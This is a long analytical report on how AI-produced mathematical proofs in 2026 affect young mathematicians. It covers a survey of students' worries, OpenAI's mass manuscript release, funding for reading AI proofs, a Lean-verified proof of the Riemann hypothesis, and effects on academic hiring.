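The 62% who paid for subscriptions themselves amount to about 112 people. Others had access through a department or university (23%), through a supervisor or research group (20%) or free from an AI lab (12%), and some ticked more than one answer. DeepTech wrote that about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month from their stipends on ChatGPT Pro. That looks like an inference, because the payment question covered who pays, not how much. Still, one respondent feared that if hiring criteria stay the same, the job market will become "a big class struggle" over who can afford the most powerful models.

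Respondents shared three concerns whatever they thought of AI in general: unequal access to computing power, the strain on reviewers, and the effects of AI beyond mathematics. Several thought it parochial to worry about mathematics when AI might kill everyone. Another had never considered issues such as misinformation or military contracts when using AI until reading the survey questions about them, so the questions may have created some of the concern that the survey measured.

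### Scooping and secrecy

One respondent's research group had presented unfinished work to a graduate student visiting from another university. The group had agreed to do this work with little help from AI and none in finding ideas. After the meeting, the visitor privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The respondent was not surprised that AI could solve it, but found it "unnerving" that the visitor had tried this without saying so first.

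In DeepTech's retelling, the group had struggled with the problem for months and had agreed with the visitor not to use AI. The respondent mentioned neither detail. The difference affects how one judges the visitor, who may not have known about the agreement and may have meant the proof as a favour. Because the visitor sent the proof to the group instead of publishing it, the group apparently kept priority but lost the chance to find its own solution.

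Other respondents described actual losses. One had "a moderate result" scooped by a group that used AI, although it was hard to tell how much the AI had contributed. Another had seen collaborators' papers "killed" by AI results on non-sofic groups and on percolation, the study of how clusters form in random networks. This respondent, who doesn't use AI, no longer knew which published problems were safe to work on. Even problems that nobody else had written down felt risky, because someone might hear of one and try to solve it with a single AI prompt.

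Few of the published comments report an actual loss. More of them describe things that people have stopped doing for fear of one:

- One respondent was afraid to tell colleagues about ongoing work, and missed doing so.
- Another had become reluctant to share even finished preprints on social media.
- A third thought it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper.
- A fourth had avoided at least two projects on well-known conjectures, because AI might solve them after two months of work.

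These changes would do damage even if people overestimate the risk, because students often find their first problems in other people's talks and lists of open questions. Tao had warned after the Navier–Stokes dispute that mathematicians might start hiding promising directions. The comments show that some already had, though nobody has measured how many.

Mathematicians who can prove only a special case usually publish it and let others extend it. One respondent thought this was no longer possible, because someone with an AI system might settle the whole problem before the paper came out. Another found it harder to justify building a theory step by step once AI had solved the problem that was meant to test it. The medallists had claimed that rapid answers could destroy fertile ground, but gave no examples. These two comments are impressions rather than case studies, but they describe one way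 this could happen.

AI-generated work can also hold up a project without scooping it. One respondent needed to understand a fully AI-generated paper to avoid repeating its results, but could not understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. The respondent's project had been stuck for several weeks.

### Supervision and learning

Several comments were about professors. On several occasions, different professors had given one respondent AI-generated proofs to check. The respondent accepted that the professors meant no offence but felt insulted at being treated as a "machine checker" rather than a collaborator. Another had noticed professors recommending AI to students who had asked for human help. A third had a supervisor who expected heavy use of AI, which left less time to learn things slowly.

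One respondent got a first paper because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations that extended an earlier result. AI could probably do them now, but the respondent learned a lot from the project and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent asks mathematicians to keep giving such problems to students even when ChatGPT could solve them. This would preserve the training, though whoever gives the problem away would wait longer for the result. It would not fully solve the student's career problem, because a hiring committee may not be impressed by a paper that AI could have written.

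Some respondents thought AI was already making them worse at mathematics. One sometimes asks a chatbot to explain an argument step by step instead of struggling with the paper, and finds it harder to struggle through the next one each time. This respondent thinks the harm outweighs the benefits. Another compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, because a reader can test every plank and cross safely without learning anything about the valley below. Before AI, this respondent added, one could usually find somebody who had walked through the valley and could describe it. These accounts agree with Max Weinreich's claim that people understand best what they work out and write up themselves, but they are self-observations, not tests of learning.

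### Faster reading and other benefits

The respondents who liked AI had practical reasons. One respondent could now understand papers much faster, because a chatbot answered most questions without a wait for the next meeting with a supervisor. The same person also used it to learn how mathematicians usually phrase things in English. Another thought AI was probably at least as helpful as their supervisor. Others used it to catch errors in their drafts or to find a key lemma in textbooks thousands of pages long. One respondent reported writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficiently, but sometimes felt a depressing loss of control over the result.

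AI also made research less intimidating for some. One respondent gets stuck less often and finds unsolved problems less daunting, since AI always suggests somewhere to begin. But people who are given several ideas may not look for others, and this respondent had missed some obvious observations as a result. Another can prove a lemma in an hour that would once have taken days, and spends the time saved organising and simplifying ideas.

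Being more productive did not always make people more hopeful. One respondent could work on several projects at once and think more about the big picture, but expected AI to overtake them at that too within a year or so. Low morale in the survey is weak evidence that the tools don't work, because some of it came from people who found that they work very well.

A few respondents reported that AI was useless to them. One gave it a simple lemma and got a faulty proof, along with a claim that the result was well known, for which it could not produce references. Another called AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and complained that the survey had not asked about its competence. This is wrong as a general verdict, since AI had already settled several famous problems by then, but it may fairly describe what one person got from one model.

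Some respondents looked forward to a change in what the profession rewards. One was relieved that new results might count for less, because this would "kill the toxic publish-or-perish culture". This person expected mathematicians to choose more carefully what to work on and to put more effort into teaching and exposition. Another hoped that universities would hire more people for their ability to explain difficult ideas. Others feared that hiring committees would instead start expecting dozens of papers from each applicant. Those committees will largely determine what happens, and most respondents have no say in their decisions.

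Others had never done mathematics in order to be first. One respondent was fairly relaxed about AI advancing the frontier because "I just wanted to know". Another loved mathematics for its beauty and couldn't see why it would become less beautiful because a machine was better at it. This respondent didn't expect to get a research job with or without AI, so perhaps had less to lose than someone who was counting on one.

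### Proof digestion, the medallists' letter and departments

Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers had both suggested giving mathematicians more credit for explaining AI-generated proofs. The survey asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if proof digestion became its main creative task. DeepTech reported that more than half of the 265 people who answered would not.

These answers don't necessarily conflict with DeepTech's report that respondents' favourite parts of mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, ahead of solving problems. Someone can love reaching an understanding through their own work without wanting to spend a career explaining a machine's work. The question also described a more extreme future than Tao had proposed, since he wanted more credit for digestion without making it most of the job. Even so, the answers give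 reason to doubt that digestion will keep young people in the profession.

Some of the objections were about money. One respondent thought that most people promoting digestion already had tenure, and could not imagine anyone paying for it on a large scale. Another disliked the word itself and associated it with AI companies. Madore's *Letter to a worried student* (2026) gives the kind of answer these respondents had heard before. The student had asked Madore, who teaches at Télécom Paris, whether to choose another career. He replied that he could not promise anything, but that computers cannot do people's understanding for them. That is a good reason to study mathematics, but it doesn't address who will employ the student afterwards.

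The survey also asked whether people had seen the medallists' letter and what they thought of it. One respondent called it "stupid and sad" and said the medallists should have stayed up all night enjoying the Navier–Stokes proof. Another was tired of tenured professors "pontificating about the value of mathematical understanding" in declarations that did nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety. People who agreed with the letter had less reason to write about it, so these comments are a poor guide to its popularity. At least one other respondent shared its main idea, that mathematicians should build understanding and not just rush to prove theorems.

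More than half of the 254 people who rated their department's response to AI rated it poorly, according to DeepTech. One described a "flailing" department where many people were angry in private but nobody had committed to anything. Another wanted official statements from departments, journals and funders instead of more personal opinions. A third respondent was most stressed by not knowing how committees would judge applicants. Universities could relieve some of that stress by publishing their criteria, even if they can't predict what AI will do.

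Some senior mathematicians had begun to work on the problem. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 24 mathematicians met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September to recommend changes to doctoral programmes, and heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs. The meeting began on the day the survey opened, so most respondents probably judged their departments before the recommendations could have had any effect.

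### Hagen's questionnaire

In late October the group blog Proofs and Prompts ran a series for people applying for doctorates and postdocs, including a post by an anonymous doctoral student. In *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), on the same blog, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut urged tenured and tenure-track colleagues to read the student's post, because he said many students thought the same way.

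The blog had also collected more than 100 reactions to OpenAI's results earlier that month, which gave Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol the idea of asking more specific questions. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) offers a choice of 6 or 14 questions, which people answer in their own words. Some are about the respondent's position in the research community and the economy, since Hagen wanted to see how material circumstances influence people's views. He checks that each person is involved in mathematical research and then posts their answers in full, with or without a name.

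Hagen's questionnaire is open to researchers at every career stage, so readers can compare how a postdoc and a professor answer the same question. Hagen says it is not a rigorous survey, and it was never meant to produce percentages. Because the answers are public, junior researchers may be recognisable from the details even if they leave out their names. The MIT students instead kept all responses anonymous and let people refuse to be quoted.

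A commenter on Hagen's post asked for an anonymous multiple-choice survey instead, because it was hard to know what mathematicians thought beyond "the few who are vocal". The commenter wanted to see how opinions varied with career stage, employment, country and home ownership. Hagen replied that others were planning something similar with the help of social scientists. Brandenberger and colleagues published their survey results five days later, but they had surveyed only graduate students and postdocs, so their figures can't show whether professors with permanent posts were less worried.

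## Reactions to the results of October to December 2026

Almost everyone who answered the MIT students' survey did so before 6 October 2026. On that day OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as Stegmüller reported in *Probleme aus der Mathematik*. A model available only inside OpenAI had written them.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI claimed 372 results, each of which resolved an open problem or made substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer published a detailed breakdown in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, also gives the number of Lean proofs. The figure in reports of more than 700 solutions was the number of manuscripts.

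| The October release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems the model tried | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a claimed result | 372 |
| Full solutions claimed | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Solutions of special cases claimed | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| Manuscripts posted | 722 |
| Manuscripts left after three withdrawals | 719 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | 300 |
| Results that came with the prompts used | 10 |

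The model made some progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The later problems may have been harder, but OpenAI had not explained how it chose them.

Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had cost millions. In August, Timothy Gowers had still seen mostly counterexamples among AI's successes, and it looked plausible that AI was largely limited to finding them. That was no longer plausible by the autumn, when only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

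Many reports gave 42% as the share that Lean had checked. This is the share of manuscripts (300 of 719), not of the 372 problems. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original conjectures.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others the day after the release. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), traces the withdrawals to one sign error, in which the model used +1 where the paper's convention required −1. With the correct sign, a count that should have been zero was not, and a theorem that the proof relied on no longer applied. Two other manuscripts used the same construction. Lean catches such mistakes, but more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean proof.

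OpenAI did not send the manuscripts to journals, so no editor was looking for referees. In practice, only the specialists who had been working on the same problems could read them.

### The first reactions

Two days after the release, the group blog Proofs and Prompts began to publish short responses from mathematicians under the title *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The title's count of solutions is far too low for October and probably dates from September, when OpenAI announced more than 100. The hosts wanted a snapshot of "gut feeling" and printed names without affiliations or career stages, to show that everyone was facing this together. As a result, readers can't use the collection to compare postdocs with professors.

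Some of the first people to respond were astonished. Tim Santens had thought one result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that they stay a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they could lie. Xiaolei Wu woke on the last day of a Chinese national holiday to find almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's field, on OpenAI's list. Wu had expected this, but perhaps a year later. Colleagues elsewhere were still claiming that the solved problems in their fields had not been very important, a stage that Wu had "already passed".

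Roman Sauer recognised his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He found his favourite trick there, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, along with a paper in which he and Sabine Braun had used it and a later paper by Hannah Alpert that extended theirs. He concluded that mathematicians should not fall back on whatever parts of their work still look human, because they would have to keep giving up more of them. He wanted them to take a much broader view of what a mathematician does.

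Nicholas Williams thought human understanding must remain the goal, but felt that an era was ending in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart. Henry Bradford worried most that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute. Bradford asked the community to agree on "a realistic pathway" for a young scholar, which neither the Leiden Declaration nor the medallists' letter had offered.

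Henry Wilton was angry. He cared about at least thirteen of the problems and expected checking and digesting all those proofs to take months. He described open problems as a resource, built by mathematicians over decades or centuries, that gives a field long-term goals and a measure of progress. If OpenAI wanted to destroy the mathematical community, he wrote, "this would be a great way to go about it". He also objected that the papers named no authors and that the models had learned to reason from work mathematicians had made freely available.

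Wilton's account explains why the speed of the results mattered as well as their number. Wu's field lost most of its list of open problems overnight, and people need to understand the answers to those problems before they can write a good new list.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected more bluntly in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026): "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likened this to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted his identities. The complaint is weaker than Wilton's because nobody asks for most mathematics.

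The New York Times also found opinion divided, in a report that ran in The Straits Times as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Alex Kontorovich told The New York Times that if a person had done this, it would be "an instant Fields Medal". Experts expected graduate students to suffer most.

### OpenAI's statement of 26 October

OpenAI changed its approach for the next release, announcing three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October. One proved the local smoothing conjecture about waves, which implies the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption computer scientists often use to argue that certain problems have no fast algorithm. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that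 holds atomic nuclei together.

This time OpenAI first asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new results. The shepherds recommended three different release strategies. This process was closer to what the Advisory Group had wanted, but there was little time for it, since OpenAI published the local smoothing proof eight days after its model found it.

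OpenAI also wrote that its manuscripts were best understood as "a form of raw research data". This was a candid admission that a correct proof nobody has read is not yet scientific understanding. But experimenters who publish raw data are expected to explain how they collected it, and OpenAI had released its prompts for only ten of the October results. Experimenters also usually analyse their data themselves, while OpenAI was leaving most of that work to other people.

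Criticism continued despite the new approach. Six days later, Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, called the papers of 6 October "atrociously written" and complained that they broke the community's rules on attribution. But he admired some of their ideas and considered the release a watershed in the history of mathematics.

### Paying people to read the proofs

On 15 October, before OpenAI's statement, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the programme's $15 million as "combined funding and resources". According to 新智元, OpenAI promised $5 million in money, plus models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million included computing and access to Claude. The foundation manages the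 grants, which pay for workshops, conferences and similar activities in which mathematicians check, understand and extend AI's results.

Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented OpenAI's pledge as a response to the backlash. Some mathematicians were unimpressed. DeepTech reports that a commenter on Terence Tao's blog said $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs. The commenter also argued that most of the money would help AI labs make sense of their own output and would not address young researchers' main concerns, which are long-term posts and how committees judge them.

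The first part of this complaint is easy to test. If a US postdoc costs $125,000 a year in salary, benefits and university overheads, a two-year post costs $250,000, and $15 million would fund 60 of them. It would fund 75 at $100,000 a year, or 50 at $150,000. Computing time can't pay salaries, so the real number would be lower. If all of Anthropic's share came as computing and model access, the remaining $10 million would fund 40 posts at $125,000 a year.

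The commenter's "few dozen" is therefore about right. American departments hired 389 new postdocs in 2018–19, so even 60 one-off posts would equal about 15% of one year's intake. The whole programme is also worth no more than the $15 million OpenAI says a customer would have paid for an effort like the Navier–Stokes proof.

The charge that the money mainly helps the labs is only partly right. A company gains when respected mathematicians correct and explain its model's proofs, because this shows that the model works. But mathematicians gain the ideas in those proofs. Two weeks earlier, the Advisory Group had asked companies to pay for this work, provided that they did not direct it. Having the foundation manage the grants partly meets that condition.

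Reading the proofs is much more expensive than producing them. Divided among October's 372 results, $15 million comes to about $40,000 each, at least forty times the estimated cost of producing one. That would pay a postdoc for roughly four months per result, which might be enough to understand many of the proofs, but not to rework them into the theory that students learn. OpenAI had also added three major results within two weeks of the announcement.

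### Free access to the models

The AI labs also offered academics their models. In July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) had promised 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access. By 10 August, the company had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, and it decided to begin with a lottery for 10,000.

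In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators. DeepTech reports that Anthropic was also giving out free Claude credits through the Simons Foundation and the National Science Foundation.

These offers could help students who had been paying for subscriptions out of their stipends. But the grants are for ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan than the $200-a-month Pro subscription that some young mathematicians had been buying for research. None of the offers included the internal model behind the October release, so they could narrow the gap between rich and poor departments, but OpenAI would still have a model that universities lacked.

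Rikab Gambhir, a theoretical particle physicist, was suspicious of such generosity from AI companies. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026) includes a parody of Martin Niemöller's lines about those who failed to speak out. In it, the companies come for the artists and then the mathematicians. The narrator is delighted when they come for the physicists, because "they gave me free tokens".

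Tristan Buckmaster was more concerned about what happens to the ideas that people type into AI tools. After his dispute with OpenAI, he gave a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study on 19 October and expanded part of it for Tao's blog. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) writes that today's students and postdocs will shape the future of mathematics, and that their seniors have a responsibility "to protect their ideas and recognize their contributions". OpenAI's academic programme does not use participants' data for training by default, which is better than the terms for personal accounts, but the company could change this setting.

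### Whether theorems were ever the point

Calegari mainly urges mathematicians to stop mourning. They can't do much about trillion-dollar companies, he argues, but they decide how to hire, publish and train students. He also thinks people exaggerate how much solving many problems changes a subject. The October release made little progress on the central problems of the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures that links number theory to other areas. Even if it had solved them all, he writes, saying that this had "solved number theory" would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

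Sergiu Klainerman of Princeton, who works on the mathematics of black holes, defended human mathematicians at greater length. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that AI's achievements don't show that it can invent concepts and theories. People train a model towards a goal they have set, such as predicting the next word, and he asks what goal of this kind could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also points out that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the mental pictures and half-formed ideas that a mathematician has before finding the words.

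Klainerman's clearest example compares two results about equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then found the structure behind this fact by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, but that Galois's theory transformed algebra. He would welcome AI systems that find proofs because people could then concentrate on ideas, much as natural scientists already leave long calculations to computers.

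The example supports his view of what matters most in mathematics, but it is less reassuring about jobs. Any department today would gladly hire Abel, and most postdocs hope to prove something far smaller than Abel's theorem. If machines take over that kind of work, young mathematicians will have to show within two years that they might do work like Galois's.

Klainerman calls Jacob Tsimerman's forecast of superhuman AI mathematicians "irresponsible", partly because it demoralises the young. That is a reason to announce a forecast carefully, but it does not affect whether the forecast is true. Klainerman himself forecasts that major advances in AI will need human ideas for the foreseeable future.

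Klainerman also wants universities to form an AI consortium that would give researchers powerful tools and enforceable protection for their unpublished ideas. Postdocs, for example, would have a right to that protection instead of depending on a company's default settings, but the universities would have to pay for the computing.

Two other contributions that month treated the outcome as a matter of policy. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, describes two futures in which scientific output rises spectacularly, at least at first. The golden age also requires new experts and an independent scientific community. If he is right, counting theorems wouldn't be enough to tell which future has arrived. Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, whose report Tao shared on his blog, was more confident that human expertise would remain essential for choosing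 questions, supplying key ideas and judging AI's results. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes the Academy's priorities, which include education, independent checking and access to AI.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, posted a four-page note on his website. He reported that he had worked with Claude for about six weeks and found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which ran to about 17 million lines.

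The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find, and Riemann proposed that all the others have real part 1/2. The positions of those other zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. If he was right, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is off by at most a constant times √x · log x. For a 20-digit x, roughly the first half of the formula's digits would then be correct.

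Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what the volunteers did:

- They used the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, the shared Lean library, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
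- Several separately written programs checked the proof itself. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false argument.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and documented them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

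Mathematicians had every detail of the November 2026 proof checked within a day, while its ideas were still hard to make out in the code. With Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they had accepted the ideas first and the details later.

Rubinstein tried to extract them. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, he wrote a guide in the ordinary language of number theory. It deals only with the zeta function and had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. He shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from two estimates, which he proves from published theorems, and an inequality he labels (M), which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. A mathematician can read this part and see why proving (M) would be enough.

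He reduces (M) to thirteen further statements, none of which he proves outright, and says which parts he takes from the Lean code. A reader who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true therefore arrives, after 265 pages, at thirteen claims with no complete written proof. Lean has checked the proof, so the conclusion isn't in doubt, but human understanding of it stopped at these claims.

A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Number theorists have published many theorems that begin "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller gave a test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be fast only under that assumption. Results that needed only the Dirichlet case no longer require the assumption, and nobody has to read Alpöge's code to use them. But someone who wants to adapt the proof to other functions needs to know which of its steps would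 still work.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, who had also worked with Claude, released a far shorter Lean version that proves the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the more readable one about 300,000. The compact edition also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Cutting the proof by a factor of more than 200 in five days suggests that much of the original's length was unrelated to the difficulty of the problem, and that AI can do some of the early work of proof digestion. But 76,000 lines of code are still not an explanation, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete human account and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

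The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and looked forward to work explaining the proof's "new ideas". Until more people have understood them, it is hard to judge whether the ideas amount to the kind of theory that Klainerman thinks AI can't invent.

### Yau's welcome and other responses

Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist and a leading figure in Chinese mathematics, called the proof a good omen and said research had entered a new era. DeepTech reports that he expects mathematics to become more like physics or chemistry, with machines often giving the answer first and people then working out the mechanism, extracting the methods and asking new questions. He thinks human taste in choosing questions will be the hardest thing to replace.

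Yau had already announced in September that he would edit a new journal for AI-assisted mathematics. At about the same time, a four-person team led by one of his former students used AI to produce the first machine-checked proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which runs to millions of lines of Lean code.

The comparison with experimental science works best when the answer is a surprise. A physicist can learn a lot from an unexpected measurement before anyone explains it. Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a bare "yes" taught them little. They had been hoping to learn why it was true. Yau's plan also depends on someone employing people to look for the mechanism. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the German Mathematical Society had insisted that mathematicians do more than check what machines produce.

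Others, including the Association for Human Mathematics, were less welcoming of the news. Dora Woodruff, one of the three students behind the MIT survey, told Scientific American about a young colleague who felt completely useless, according to DeepTech.

Only a month earlier, Tao had publicly estimated that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together in about 2050. An Italian mathematician had by then been working on it independently for nearly 12 years. According to DeepTech, he rushed out his own manuscript at almost the same time as Alpöge's announcement, before he had finished polishing it.

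## Hiring, funding and competition for posts

Three quarters of the graduate students and postdocs in the MIT survey expected AI to make tenure-track jobs harder to get. This could happen for several separate reasons. Universities might spend money on AI that they would otherwise have spent on people. They might keep hiring but find it harder to recognise good applicants, or end up favouring those who could pay for the best models. Students might also run out of problems to learn on. Some mathematicians instead expect AI to make people with their training more valuable.

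### Computing time instead of postdocs

One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoc grant of $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI tokens for a professor, which the companies that profit from them insist are just as good. The respondent had "no faith" that administrators would choose well. Another feared that institutions would cut research grants once they saw human mathematicians as irrelevant.

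If anything, $40,000 understates the cost of a postdoc. If benefits and overheads bring it to $125,000 a year, a postdoc costs more than sixty times as much as $2,000 of tokens. But $2,000 doesn't buy much research. OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, and its model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, $2,000 pays for between 2 and 20 attempts. Two attempts would give about a one-in-six chance of any result, and 20 would produce nearly two results on average. The professor would also need access to a model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

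A postdoc is also paid to teach, give talks, choose questions and work out what the AI's proofs mean. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), who teach at MIT, expect that teachers will still be needed. They point out that students still go to classes even though excellent lectures and textbooks have been free online for years. Universities have kept paying for teaching despite having cheaper ways to deliver information.

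Thomas Koberda was less sure of this in *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a published conversation with Alex Kontorovich. They discussed a plan that the University of Chicago considered, but apparently did not carry out, to replace much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT. Kontorovich asked why anyone would pay Chicago's tuition to learn French from a chatbot. He also thought the unpopularity of Zoom lessons during the pandemic showed that most people want to learn in a room with other people.

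Teaching duties protect some academic jobs more than others. A department can't easily cut the post of someone who teaches calculus to 200 engineers. A postdoc paid from a professor's research grant, however, may teach little or nothing, and the professor can ask for computing time instead in the next grant proposal. The respondent was describing a fear, not a decision a university had made. But if universities do start replacing people with AI, they will probably begin with these research postdocs, whose jobs are the usual way into a permanent post.

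### Papers as evidence of ability

Even if universities keep all their posts, AI can make it harder to fill them well, because a good publication may no longer show its author's ability, as Matt Baker pointed out. Papers are useful evidence only if weaker applicants seldom have impressive ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are strong mathematicians. Before AI, 80% of the strong mathematicians have a strong publication record, and so do 10% of the other applicants. AI then raises the share among the other applicants to 60% and leaves the share among the strong mathematicians unchanged.

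| Out of 100 applicants | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a strong record | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Other applicants with a strong record | 8 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Everyone with a strong record | 24 | 64 |
| Share of strong records that belong to strong applicants | 67% | 25% |

A committee that picked a name at random would find a strong applicant 20% of the time, so a good record that identifies one 25% of the time is almost worthless. This can happen without anyone cheating or becoming worse at mathematics. The strong applicants in the example have the same papers as before, but each now has 63 rivals with an equally good record, up from 23.

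The committee could respond by raising its standard. If strong mathematicians also get more out of AI than weak ones, a higher standard might separate the two groups again, and the university would be choosing people who do good research with the available tools. But it could also reward whoever produces the most papers or pays for the most computing. The respondent who expected committees to demand dozens of papers feared this outcome.

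One survey respondent had published a couple of papers that were "essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs", a real example of papers that are misleading about their author. The results were nice and the papers looked good on a CV, but the respondent wasn't proud of them. Still, only about 30 people in the survey used AI to produce complete proofs, so by early autumn the change was probably much smaller than in the invented example. How much smaller depends on how many of the 30 would have had weak records without AI, which the survey didn't cover.

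Another respondent worried that AI had made older papers less valuable too, because a model could now prove in one attempt what had taken countless hours. In hiring, however, older papers may count for more, because a committee can be fairly sure that a preprint dated 2023 is its author's own work. For the next few years, this would favour postdocs who built up a record before AI could do research over students who finish their doctorates in 2027 or later and have no such papers.

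### The price of the best models

The AI subscription that many mathematicians use for research costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That is 8% of a $30,000 stipend but less than 2% of a professor's $150,000 salary. If AI helps people write papers and publications help them get jobs, the applicants with the least money are at a disadvantage.

Dislike of working with AI can limit access, as can a lack of money. One respondent thought heavy use of AI would make it possible to keep up with other applicants, but didn't enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and would rather not do it. This respondent expected to be slightly less employable as a result, and might prefer to leave.

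Cheap AI tools may perform closer to expensive ones than their prices suggest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by Shurui Liu of Stanford, describes a free program called Rethlas. One AI agent writes a proof and another checks it for errors, and they repeat this until the second agent finds none. Running on the ordinary GPT-5.5 model, Rethlas proved a statement in algebra in 44 minutes. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, used alone, gave a wrong proof of the same statement. Liu helped build Rethlas and selected the examples, and the program still uses up tokens, but the result shows that a student who can set up the software well can sometimes do without the top subscription.

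AI may also reduce an older inequality in access to experts. Kontorovich imagines someone in India with Ramanujan's talent learning advanced number theory from an AI at a public library. He thinks most people lack the drive to learn that way, but for those who have it, a $200-a-month AI subscription is cheap compared with moving to a university that employs the right expert.

*AI and Mathematical Research*, by three German professors (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026), proposes principles for research with AI, including the rule that access to AI must not make existing inequalities worse. A department could do much to meet this rule by buying subscriptions for everyone. Subscriptions for 50 graduate students would cost $120,000 a year, about the cost of one postdoc at the rate used above. A department with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between giving its students equal access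 and keeping a job that one of them might have applied for.

### First problems for students

Supervisors often give students problems that they could solve faster themselves, and AI increases what supervisors lose by doing this. If a model can solve the problem in an afternoon, a supervisor who gives it to a student may wait six months for the same theorem, and somebody else may publish it first.

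Koberda worries most that the training of mathematicians will break down and that people will be unable to restart it. Mathematicians could preserve this training by continuing to give problems to students, as one survey respondent asked, but a student would not get a paper from a problem that a model had already solved.

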